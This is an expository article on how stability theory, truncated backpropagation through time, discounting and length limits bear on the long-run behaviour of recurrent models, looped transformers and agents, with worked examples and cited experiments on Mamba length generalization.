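# Stability theory and the behavior of AI systems over long autonomous episodes

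## AI systems as repeated maps, and what a long-run bound would say

Stability theory is the mathematical study of the long-run behavior of systems whose present state determines their next one. It covers whether such a system stays within limits, settles down or diverges, and whether a small disturbance fades or grows. Its best-known tool, the Lyapunov function, is more than a century old. From the mid-twentieth century, engineers used control theory, which builds on stability theory, to make aircraft, power grids and chemical plants predictable, even though they could not model them completely.

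Many AI systems can be described as repeated maps, in which each step acts on the result of the one before. A language model uses its own earlier words to produce the next one, and a coding agent edits a file and then works from the edited file. Developers mostly train such systems on short stretches of experience and then run them for much longer, so it is useful to know which guarantees from stability theory still apply, to which systems, and whether the guaranteed quantity matters. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) are hopeful, and treat a whole generative model as a stack of nested dynamical systems, each of which can be handled with its own tools from control theory.

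### One equation

A single equation covers all of these systems:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

The state s(t) is everything the system carries from one step to the next, such as a vector of numbers inside a network, the text in a context window, or files on a disk. The input x(t) is what arrives from outside at step t, and the transition map F turns s(t) and x(t) into the next state, s(t+1). If the system picks its outputs at random, the random draws count as part of x(t). A loop is closed when the system's outputs change its later inputs. The training horizon is the number of steps over which the training procedure computes and corrects the model's errors, and the deployment horizon is the number of steps the trained system runs.

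Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, starts with the simplest case, h(t+1) = a·h(t) + c. If a = 0.5 and c = 2, a state that starts at zero moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and on toward 4. With a = 0.9 and the same c, it approaches 20. In both cases, any change to the state is multiplied by a at every step, so its effect dies out. When F is nonlinear, its derivative replaces a. When the state has many components, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the effect of a small change in each component on each component of the next state.

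In one dimension, a disturbance multiplied by a factor below 1 shrinks at every step. For a matrix, two measures of size matter, and they can be very different. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in one application. The spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, sets the rate of growth or decay over many applications. Buehlmaier gives the example of a 2×2 matrix with 0.9 in both diagonal entries, 5 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left. It can stretch a disturbance about fivefold in one step, yet every disturbance eventually decays, by a factor that approaches 0.9 per step.

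### Three loops

Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four axes along which a generative model evolves: tokens, depth, generation and interaction. Distinguishing three loops is enough for questions about long runs.

One map runs over tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A recurrent network keeps a hidden vector of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, so s is the vector and x is the token. When the network reads its own output as the next token, the system is a closed loop. A standard transformer instead works from the whole sequence so far, so its state is that sequence, which grows by one token per step. Most stability theorems assume a state of fixed dimension, so they fit recurrent networks much better.

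Another loop runs through the depth of a looped transformer, which applies the same block of weights repeatedly. An ordinary transformer passes its activations once through a stack of different layers, so it has no long-run behavior in depth. In Buehlmaier's looped transformer, each repetition keeps a fraction of the old hidden state, adds the block's output and re-injects the same encoded text. Here t counts repetitions and x never changes.

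The remaining loop is an agent acting on an environment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take the state to be the full context window plus any persistent memory. The harness, the software around the model, selects which part of that state the model sees, runs the tools it calls, and writes the results back. F therefore contains the model, the harness and the outside world, and Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that the outside world is unknown, only partly observed and beyond the model's control. Nobody can write this F down or differentiate it. As a partial substitute, *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) converts successive states to vectors with an embedding and measures the distances between them. This gives a trajectory that can be plotted, but a short distance between two texts is not evidence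 that either is right.

These loops are nested. Each agent action requires a run of token generation, and each token requires a pass through the model's layers. An agent that performs 200 actions of 500 tokens each goes through 200 steps of the action loop and 100,000 of the token loop, so a guarantee of stability "for 10,000 steps" means little unless it specifies the loop. A stability proof for one loop also does not establish stability in the next. For example, the hidden state can settle within every pass while the agent still deletes the wrong file.

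### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a learned map imitates a true one, and both start from the same state. Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps. Assume that the learned map's one-step error, measured from the true state, never exceeds ε. Assume also that the learned map never magnifies the distance between two states by more than a factor λ, its Lipschitz constant. After one more step the error has two sources. The model starts from a slightly wrong place, which contributes at most λ·e(t), and it applies a slightly wrong rule, which contributes at most ε:

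e(t+1) ≤ λ·e(t) + ε

Since e(0) = 0, the bound runs ε, then ε(1 + λ), then ε(1 + λ + λ²), and in general

e(T) ≤ ε(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1))

The sum equals ε(λ^T − 1)/(λ − 1) when λ differs from 1, and εT when λ = 1. The argument is standard. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a version for models that predict probabilities, and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) and *ATLAS* (2026) give it in a few lines for world models, which are learned simulators that predict what follows from an action. If the two trajectories start apart, the sum gains a term λ^T·e(0). *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) derives the same formula, up to a constant, for systems with λ below 1 under a steady disturbance.

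With ε = 0.01 the bound comes to:

| λ | after 10 steps | after 100 steps | after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

At λ = 0.9, the error bound levels off at ε/(1 − λ) = 0.1. At λ = 1 it grows linearly, and at λ = 1.05 it grows exponentially. But after ten steps the three bounds are still within a factor of two, so a developer who tests over ten steps would have trouble telling the cases apart.

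Teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models, makes this worse because it replaces the model's own output with the correct text at every step. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this replacement as a correction that drives the tracking error to zero in a single step. In terms of the recursion, training then reduces ε without exposing the model to the effect of λ. Reinforcement learning does expose the model to its earlier mistakes, because it scores the model's own complete outputs.

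This bound can be very loose. With the 2×2 matrix above, disturbing the second component by 0.01 at every step produces a true error that settles at about 5. The recursion uses the worst one-step stretch, so λ is about 5.16 and the bound is already near 32,000 after ten steps. A λ above 1 therefore means that this proof fails, but the system may still be stable. Contraction metrics can make the proof work by changing how distance is measured.

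Where ε is measured also matters. In the derivation above, ε is the error at true states, which are the kind found in training data, and λ belongs to the learned model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts the Lipschitz condition on the true dynamics instead. This gives the same sum, but ε must then also cover the states the model reaches on its own, on which it was not trained. Training also usually minimizes an average error, while ε is a worst case, so a low training loss does not bound ε in either version.

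Their measurements give an idea of how errors grow in practice. On a simulated running cheetah, steered mostly by a competent policy, a model trained on horizons of at most 3 steps had a squared error of 0.26 after one step, 17.4 after 16, 25.6 after 100 and 34.1 after 200. A model trained on horizons of up to 100 steps had errors of 0.19, 0.29, 0.45 and 1.38 at the same points. The training horizon may not explain the whole difference, since the second model predicts the endpoint directly instead of feeding its predictions back in, but Li and colleagues report that recurrent models also improved when retrained on the long horizon. The short-horizon model's error grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so the growth is not exponential. It presumably slows because a simulated cheetah can only be in so many positions. A third model, built on the physics of rigid bodies, became numerically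 unstable and gave no finite prediction at 200 steps.

### Five guarantees

The recursion needs a true trajectory to compare with, but a chatbot or a coding agent has no single correct trajectory, so we have to choose something else to guarantee. The candidates below are ordered roughly from least to most informative about behavior. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) formally defines the second, third and fourth.

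1. Bounded state: the state never leaves some fixed finite region.
2. Return to a target: after a disturbance the state comes back to a chosen point or set. Lyapunov functions prove this.
3. Merging of trajectories: two copies of the system that start differently but receive the same inputs end up doing the same thing. Contraction metrics prove this.
4. Avoidance of a forbidden set: from any permitted start, the state never enters a region that the designer has marked as unsafe. The usual proof uses a barrier function, which certifies that trajectories cannot cross the edge of a safe region.
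5. Correct completion: the system does the task it was given.

Boundedness alone is a weak guarantee, because a bounded system can still be chaotic. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows this with a small language model. At each step, the model's next input is the probability-weighted average of all its token vectors, rather than a single chosen token, placed after a fixed prompt. This average cannot leave the region that the token vectors span, so the state always stays bounded. Yet in a scan over the sampling temperature and the strength of a vector added inside the network, 30% of the grid points met a test for chaos, in which nearby states separate exponentially. Most of the others settled into a repeating loop of text. Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system because its context grows, so the 30% figure is not evidence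 about chatbots.

A system can have a property later in the list without having all the earlier ones. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the rule x(k+1) = x(k)/2 − k/2 − 1. If one copy starts at 0 and another at 8, the gap between them halves at every step, but both head toward minus infinity. Comparing the copies with each other would not reveal this drift. In another of their examples, every trajectory converges to the same circular path, but two that start close together can first move arbitrarily far apart. Tran and colleagues also prove that, for reasonably smooth systems, neither problem occurs on a closed, bounded region that the system never leaves. Boundedness is on the list mainly because other proofs use it.

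Avoiding unsafe states does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal. Dawson and colleagues note that a controller that combines progress toward a goal with a strict safety constraint can deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. A robot could then stay in front of an obstacle forever while still satisfying the safety constraint.

A system can have the first four properties without the fifth. For example, a thermostat's sensor might read three degrees too high, so that when the occupant asks for 20 °C, the room follows T(t+1) = 0.5·T(t) + 8.5. From any start between 10 and 30 °C, the temperature stays in that range and never enters the forbidden zones below 5 and above 35. Its distance from 17 halves at every step, as does the difference between any two rooms following this rule. But the room settles three degrees below what the occupant asked for, and the same stability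 undoes any correction. If someone warms the room to 20, the controller takes it to 18.5, then 17.75, and back toward 17.

For the thermostat, the proof can be corrected by changing the target from 17 to 20, after which the claim of return fails, as it should. This works because the right target is a number one can write down. For an instruction like "fix this bug and break nothing else", most of the difficulty is in specifying which final states are correct. Zhang and colleagues propose calling an agent's run stable if its expected distance to the set of "goal-consistent states" never increases. They leave the distance to be chosen for each task, and an agent that does nothing can meet the definition.

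A trained network can also converge reliably to a state from which its output layer can no longer recover the answer. Buehlmaier trained a tiny looped transformer to copy a symbol across six filler positions, using exactly 8 repetitions of its block. Accuracy was 100% at 8 repetitions, 89% at 9 and 42% at 10. From 12 on it was at chance, about 7%, and it stayed there once the state had settled. Yet the settled state was more stable than before training by the usual measure, the spectral radius of its Jacobian, which on two test inputs was about 0.72, compared with 0.84 at initialization. When Buehlmaier instead drew the number of repetitions at random from 7 to 16 during training, the best run answered well across that range and degraded outside it.

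## What training on short stretches leaves out: the biases of truncated backpropagation

Developers train on short stretches mainly to save memory. Gradient descent requires computing how each weight affected the loss, and when the same weights act at every step, one early use of a weight can affect every later loss. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) tracks all these effects by treating the T steps of a run as T layers of one deep network. It has to store the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to T, and it updates the weights only once per run. Truncated BPTT cuts the run into windows and tracks effects only within each window. This makes training on long sequences practical, but the resulting gradient is not the gradient of the loss over the whole run.

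### The deleted term

Write θ for the weights, so that s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t), θ), and let the total loss L be the sum of the losses ℓ(1), …, ℓ(T) at the individual steps. BPTT runs the system forward and then works backward from the last step. At each step it computes p(t), the effect of a small change in the state s(t) on the losses from step t onward:

p(T) = ∂ℓ(T)/∂s(T)

p(t) = ∂ℓ(t)/∂s(t) + p(t+1)·J(t)

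Here J(t) is the Jacobian of s(t+1) with respect to s(t). The first term of p(t) is the effect on the loss at step t itself. The second is the effect on all later losses, which has to pass through the next state. If B(t) is the direct effect of θ on s(t), with the previous state held fixed, the full gradient is

dL/dθ = p(1)·B(1) + p(2)·B(2) + … + p(T)·B(T)

Truncated BPTT with windows of K steps uses the same equations but drops p(t+1)·J(t) at the last step of each window. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) presents it in this form. The effect of a weight on a loss k steps later contains a product of k Jacobians, and truncation deletes every such product that crosses a window boundary. How much this matters depends on how fast the products shrink as k grows, which also determines whether a disturbance to the state dies out.

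### Cutting the gradient versus resetting the state

Truncation in this sense stops the gradient at the boundary between windows but does not change the state. In the version that Tallec and Ollivier describe as usual, the last state of one window becomes the first state of the next. The network can therefore use information from the distant past, although it gets no direct training signal for having stored it. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out that even a gradient reaching back a single step can indirectly produce longer memory if the state happens to preserve the information. Other training procedures start every window from a zero state, which cuts off the information as well as the gradient.

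Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, measured the two losses separately on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a moving reference without observing its own velocity. The policy, a small transformer, could infer velocity from its stored record of earlier steps. Keeping the record but stopping all gradients through it raised the final tracking error by 34%, while restricting the policy to the current step raised it by 107%. When the policy could observe its exact velocity, neither change made a noticeable difference.

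If a procedure both resets the state and cuts the gradient, each window has an error at either end. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, bound the two together. Suppose that products of k Jacobians shrink like ρ^k for some ρ below 1. Then the error in one step's contribution to the gradient is at most

C₁·ρ^(steps since the window began) + C₂·ρ^(steps until the window ends)

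The first term comes from the wrong starting state and the second from the missing future losses. Both are small in the middle of a window, so a developer can compute gradients over a longer window and discard a margin at each end. On a standard benchmark for modeling dynamical systems, with a 16-unit recurrent network, margins of 40 steps reduced the median gradient error from 1.33 to 0.012. A network trained with these margins had a test error 12% higher than one trained with full BPTT, but took less than a fifth of the time to train. However, margins of 20 steps gave 2.25 times the error of full BPTT, while margins of 10 gave 1.51 times, so a more accurate gradient did not reliably produce a better model within the fixed number of updates.

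### How much of the gradient goes missing

The size of the cut is easy to compute for the earlier one-number system, h(t+1) = a·h(t) + θ, where the constant is now a trainable weight and a lies between 0 and 1. Raising θ by one unit eventually raises h by 1/(1 − a). A gradient that goes back only K steps counts 1 + a + … + a^(K−1), which equals (1 − a^K)/(1 − a). The missing fraction is exactly a^K:

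| a | long-run effect of θ | missing at K = 10 | missing at K = 100 | missing at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Common implementations lose more than this, because they backpropagate each loss only to the start of its window. The first loss in a window is backpropagated through one step, and only the last through all K. With a = 0.99 and windows of 100 steps, the average missing fraction of the gradient is 63%. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (Aicher, Foti and Fox, 2019) avoids this by going back 2K steps for every K losses, so that each loss is backpropagated through at least K steps.

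When λ = a, the long-run effect in the second column is also the factor by which one-step errors build up. With a = 0.9, that factor is 10, and a 100-step window misses almost none of the effect of changing θ. With a = 0.999, the factor is 1,000, and the same window misses 90% of the effect. Short windows are therefore least informative about the slow directions, which are the ones in which a system drifts furthest.

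Truncation can discard much of the gradient in trained language models. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (Merin, 2026) measured this loss in nine looped models, where K counts repetitions of the block instead of tokens. One of them, Huginn-3.5B, was trained by backpropagating through the last 8 repetitions. When it runs for 32 repetitions, keeping only the last 8 loses about 36% of the gradient, keeping the last 4 loses 62%, and keeping only the last one loses 90%. In another model, Ouro-1.4B, the backward signal grows instead of shrinking, so keeping two of its four repetitions still loses 81%.

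Yet the damage to training seems to be much smaller than these percentages suggest. In short fine-tuning runs on a model called Parcae, backpropagating through only one of 32 repetitions raised the loss by about 0.04 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error), while training the repeated block at all lowered it by 0.18. These runs started from trained models, so they are weak evidence about training from scratch. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a looped model whose developers backpropagated through only the last repetition in a training run of about 6.3 trillion tokens. Merin could not show that the missing share predicts how much truncation harms training better than simple rules that need no measurement, and in the quadrotor experiments the size of a deleted gradient did not predict which cut would do more harm.

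The one-number example suggests why dropping a large part of the gradient can be harmless. In that example, the missing part has the same sign as the part that remains, so gradient descent still moves toward the right value of θ, but more slowly. Truncation becomes dangerous when early and late effects have opposite signs.

### When early and late effects disagree

Tallec and Ollivier designed a task called influence balancing around this problem. In a row of 23 units, each unit keeps half of its own value at every step and adds half of its right neighbor's. The 10 leftmost units also receive +θ, and the other 13 receive −θ. Training adjusts θ so that the leftmost unit reaches 1. Raising θ first raises that unit, because the positive inputs are closer, and later lowers it, because there are more negative inputs. They compare this to setting the daily dose of a drug whose effects change after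 a delay. In the long run the leftmost unit settles at 2·(10 − 13)·θ = −6θ, so the correct θ is −1/6.

Truncated BPTT diverged with windows of 10 and 100 steps and converged with 200. The 100-step window failed even though a signal can cross the whole row in 23 steps. Once the state has settled, the apparent effect of θ on a loss depends on how many steps, i, the gradient is traced back. The effect is +10 at i = 10, peaks at about +16 near i = 20, falls to zero near i = 41 and reaches its true value of −6 only around i = 60. In a 100-step window, the first 40 losses therefore give gradients with the wrong sign, and these outweigh the gradients from the other 60, leaving an average of about +0.6. The average has the correct sign only for windows longer than about 110 steps. A smaller learning rate does not help, because θ still moves in the wrong direction, only more slowly.

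A practical case is the automatic tuning of learning rates, where the "state" is a network in training and each step is one update of its weights. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned learning rates to minimize the loss after a limited number of updates. A small rate quickly reduces noise in the loss, while the benefits of a large rate appear later. Even with a horizon of 100 updates, the tuned rates were several orders of magnitude too small. This error came from the short horizon of the objective, so computing the exact gradient would not have corrected it.

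### A bound for systems that forget

Aicher and colleagues give conditions under which truncation is provably safe. Let φ(k) be the size of the gradient of a loss with respect to the state k steps earlier. They assume that beyond some lag τ this shrinks geometrically on average:

E[φ(k+1)] ≤ β·E[φ(k)] for all k ≥ τ, with β < 1

The assumption is weaker than contraction, which Miller and Hardt required of their "stable" recurrent models, since single steps may expand and individual sequences may violate it. If, in addition, the direct effect of the weights on the state never exceeds M, the bias of a gradient truncated at K ≥ τ steps is at most

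M·E[φ(τ)]·β^(K−τ)/(1 − β)

The proof sums the deleted terms as a geometric series. The effect on training depends on the relative bias δ, the size of the error divided by the size of the true gradient. Aicher and colleagues prove that gradient descent still approaches a point where the true gradient is zero if the network is smooth, the gradients have limited variance, and δ stays below 1. Their bound on the squared gradient after N updates is 1/(1 − δ) times the bound for exact gradients. Because the bound falls as 1/√N, reaching a given value can take 1/(1 − δ)² times as many updates, or four times as many at δ = 0.5. On the influence balancing task with 100-step windows, δ is about 1.1, so the theorem does not apply.

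Their algorithm estimates the decay rate during training and picks K to keep δ below a chosen value. On two collections of English text, it did about as well as the best fixed K, and the gradients of the best networks decayed geometrically on average. But with large networks and no regularization, the estimated β was often close to or above 1, and the recommended K became impractically large.

The bound assumes that distant influence already fades, so it only covers systems that lose little from truncation. As β approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − β) grows without limit, and if influence does not decay, there is no bound. The decay rate also depends on the current weights, not on the task. When Aicher and colleagues trained a network to repeat ten symbols after a delay, gradients faded quickly early in training and a small K looked sufficient, but the required K rose as the network learned to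 remember. A network trained with a fixed window of 5 steps never learned the task. Fast decay measured in such a network might only reflect that it had learned no long memory.

### Unbiased gradients and their price

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias by choosing the truncation points at random. At each step, their method cuts the gradient with probability c and otherwise multiplies the term p(t+1)·J(t) by 1/(1 − c), so that on average the term counts exactly once, as in full BPTT. Without this reweighting, random truncation would still favor short-term effects, because longer paths are more likely to be cut.

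The reweighting increases the variance of the updates. With c = 1/50, a path that survives 200 steps gets a weight of about 57, so rare long windows can dominate an update. Tallec and Ollivier reduce this effect by lowering c the longer a window has lasted, which makes the weights grow polynomially instead of exponentially. On influence balancing, their method converged in all five runs with an average window of 16 steps. The gain on real text was small. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, a network trained to predict characters needed 1.43 bits per character on test data with fixed 50-step windows and 1.40 with random windows averaging 50 steps. Published results for similar networks were already between 1.26 and 1.38, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-tuned models.

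Real-time recurrent learning avoids the backward pass altogether. It carries the derivative of the state with respect to the weights, G(t), forward along with the state:

G(t+1) = J(t)·G(t) + B(t+1)

Real-time recurrent learning needs no stored history and drops no part of the gradient. But a layer of n units has about n² recurrent weights, so G, which tracks how each unit's state depends on each weight, has about n³ entries. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) reports that each update takes on the order of n⁴ operations. For 1,000 units, that means a billion stored numbers and a trillion operations per step. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) reduces the computation to linear by using a single layer with diagonal recurrence, in which no unit's state feeds into another unit at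 the next step. Extending this to several layers remains an open problem.

A third family of methods needs only forward runs. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, record how the loss changes, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) adapts this to short windows. Each trial keeps its own state from one window to the next and adds up all the noise it has received so far, so a loss can be attributed to noise added many windows earlier. The estimate is unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the loss. With 1,000 parallel trials, the method matched exact real-time recurrent learning on influence balancing. In the paper's version of that task, truncated BPTT moved in the right direction with windows of 100 steps but not with 1 or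 10. On a simulated swimming robot, the method did as well on partial episodes as ordinary evolution strategies did on full ones, and ordinary evolution strategies failed on partial episodes.

Noise is again the difficulty, since the variance tends to grow with the number of weights. But Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, train recurrent networks with forward runs only and report convergence that matches BPTT or beats it by up to 19 times, with far less memory.

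Some truncation can help despite its bias. If the Jacobian products grow, the exact gradient grows with them and may change wildly with tiny changes in the weights. On a small problem involving learning rates that Vicol and colleagues studied, exact real-time recurrent learning got stuck on a jagged loss surface, and their own method succeeded partly because it smooths the surface. In the quadrotor experiments with hidden velocity, when the gradient was multiplied by 0.8 at each link between physical states, it did no harm to cut one of the two routes through memory, the one that runs back through earlier actions. On the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole, training without this reduction was too unstable to allow any comparison. Even an exact gradient over T steps contains no information about losses after step T.

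### Discounting, capped episodes and context windows

In reinforcement learning, the best-known short-horizon bias is in the objective itself, rather than in the gradient as with truncated BPTT. An agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards after each reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. The effective horizon is usually taken to be 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of an immediate one, so a perfectly trained agent would take one point now over 20,000 points then. Developers accept this bias because a lower γ can make training steadier. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering γ is not an option when the task is long and the reward comes only at the end.

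Language-model training mostly avoids this bias. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, so a correct final answer earns the same reward after 100 tokens or 10,000. With γ below 1, longer answers would earn less, which some developers want. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used discounting to shorten the answers of four models, with no loss of accuracy on average.

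A similar decay can still enter through the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value model to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and uses a second decay factor, typically 0.95, to limit noise. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the reward reaching the value model's training target shrinks by this factor with each token of distance from the end. A position 100 tokens before the end receives 0.6% of the reward, and one 1,000 tokens before the end receives practically nothing. They removed the decay for the value model and varied it for the policy. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the policy solved 34.3% with a factor of 0.9 and 41.9% with 0.99, but only 29.4% with no decay, because removing all of the bias let in too much noise, as with random truncation.

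Training episodes can also be cut short by a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes this truncation from termination, where no further reward is possible. In a truncated episode, the algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. This estimate replaces the missing future, much as an estimate of p(t+1)·J(t) would in BPTT. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent in a small grid world with two goals failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time when it treated the time limit as a real ending.

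For language models, the limit is a maximum response length, and many training setups score an unfinished answer as wrong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which a limit of about 8,000 tokens at first cut off roughly 40% of responses. Training can then raise the score just by making answers shorter. *DAPO* (2025) describes the same penalty as noise, because it punishes sound reasoning for its length, and tests leaving the cut-off responses out of the loss. Excluding them removes the pressure toward short answers but provides no training signal about what happens beyond the limit.

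Context windows are another hard limit. Inside the window, attention connects any two tokens directly, so a transformer's gradient does not have to pass through a long chain of Jacobians over time. Ordinary training provides neither the text from before the window nor a gradient through it. Developers often lengthen the window only late in training. Dory's developers lengthened it from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens for roughly the last 5% of the training data.

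Some systems process long texts in segments and pass stored states forward without gradients, which reintroduces truncated BPTT. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proves that the truncated gradient is exact for an objective that treats the older stored states as constants, and concludes that training is then fully aligned with how the model runs. The theorem is correct but nearly true by definition, because truncating the gradient means treating those states as constants. The objective ignores that the states change when the weights change. On influence balancing, the truncated gradient is exact in the same sense, but following it makes θ diverge.

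## How recurrent models behave past their training length

A recurrent model has no context window, and processing each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, drew wide interest largely because of this efficiency. But several Mamba models that work well up to their training length of 2,048 tokens fail badly within a few thousand more tokens.

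The standard test of recurrent models past their training length is open-loop. The model always reads real text, as in teacher forcing, so one wrong prediction cannot cause another. If predictions get worse with position, the cause must lie in how the model updates or reads its state.

### Perplexity by position

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measure the failure with position-wise perplexity. If q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

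PPL(t) = exp(average of −log q at position t, over many texts)

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Let p* be the lowest perplexity the model reaches within its training horizon. The model length-generalizes up to position T if its perplexity never rises above p*, even slightly, between the position where it reaches p* and T.

Many of the recorded failures are large. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters on books. Its perplexity rose from 21 with contexts of about 4,000 tokens to 2,320 with 8,000 tokens, and was roughly 7,500 with both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Choosing at random from the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000.

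Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found similar failures in Mamba-1, in Mamba-2 and in gated linear attention, another recurrent design, which they trained on sequences of 512 tokens. When they trained models from scratch, short training sequences made failure more likely, and larger models needed longer sequences to avoid it. More surprisingly, training on more tokens in total also made failure more likely. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, began to fail only after it had trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, 7.5 times the amount a common rule of thumb recommends.

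### A bounded state that keeps growing

Divergence of the state would be the obvious explanation. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the standard deviation of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048. But Mamba's update rule does not allow the state to grow forever. Each component of the state follows

h(t+1) = e^(−aΔ)·h(t) + Δ·u

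Here a is a positive constant after training, while the step size Δ and the new content u depend on the current token. Each Mamba block normalizes its input, so for any given weights there are limits D and U such that Δ ≤ D and |u| ≤ U. Now let

M = U·D/(1 − e^(−aD))

If h is at −M or M, the first term shrinks it by at least as much as the second term can add. The range from −M to M is therefore a forward invariant set, so the state, which starts at zero, never leaves it.

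A bounded state can keep growing long after the training horizon if some of its components are slow. If aΔ = 0.0001 and u is constant, a component reaches 19% of its final level after 2,048 steps and 56% after 8,192, so training on 2,048 tokens never produces the larger values. Short training windows also give the least gradient information about such slow components.

Mamba has a bounded state, the first guarantee on the earlier list, but it still fails past its training length. Its state moves into a region that training did not cover, and boundedness does not guarantee that the rest of the network gives sensible outputs there.

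### The unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the unexplored states hypothesis as the general explanation. They argue that a recurrent model fails to generalize to longer sequences when its training covers only some of the states those sequences produce. With enough training, the model overfits to the states it has seen. This would explain why short training horizons and long training both hurt length generalization.

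They also introduce a measure called Effective Remembrance. It compares the model's prediction after reading a whole text with its prediction after reading only the tokens from position t onward:

EffRem(t) = ½ · (sum over all tokens of |q_full − q_from t|)

The measure is 0 if removing the first t tokens makes no difference to the prediction, and it is at most 1. In stability theory terms, it tests whether trajectories merge. One copy of the model reaches position t with a state built from the earlier text, another starts there from a zero state, and both then read the same tokens. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested at four times its training horizon, removing even a small number of initial tokens changed the prediction substantially, although in ordinary text one would expect those tokens to have almost no effect thousands of tokens later. Because both copies are far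 past the training horizon by then, this is evidence that early tokens still disturb the output, not that the model uses them well.

To test the hypothesis more directly, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained existing Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps on windows of the usual length, but changed each window's initial state, which is normally zero.

| Initial state in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
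| Random noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence ("state passing") | Length generalization to 32,000 tokens at every size |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same sequence, as in truncated BPTT | About the same as state passing |

Results improved when the initial states more closely resembled real ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that noise fails in the largest model because the values in its state depend strongly on one another, while the noise values are independent. After 500 steps of state passing, about 0.1% of the original training budget, Mamba-2 models with a training length of 2,000 tokens generalized to sequences of 128,000. Mamba-1 needed 1,000 steps.

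Truncated BPTT still stopped the gradient at every window boundary, but it carried the state over, and the failure disappeared. The main problem with short windows here was therefore resetting the state, more than cutting off the gradient.

After additional training with state passing, the values in the model's state were larger than in the original model at almost all positions, but their spread hardly changed past the training horizon. State passing therefore did not work by keeping the state small. The training changed how the state evolves, and perhaps also how well the model reads unusual states. The experiments do not show how much each change contributed.

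### Models that agree only up to the training horizon

The hypothesis does not say what a model will do in states that training left out. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, study this question in a linear recurrent network, for which they can calculate all the best solutions. The network reads y(t) and predicts y(t+1):

h(t+1) = W₁·h(t) + W₂·y(t)

prediction of y(t+1) = W₃·h(t+1)

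When the state starts at zero, each prediction is a weighted sum of all inputs so far. The weight on the input from i steps before the latest one is the response M(i) = W₃·W₁^i·W₂. Training on T steps involves only the first T responses. Kamber and Parhi prove that if the state is large enough and the data varied enough, all solutions with the lowest possible training loss have the same first T responses. But these solutions include one for every possible characteristic polynomial of W₁, so the eigenvalues of W₁, which govern growth and decay after step T, can be arbitrarily large.

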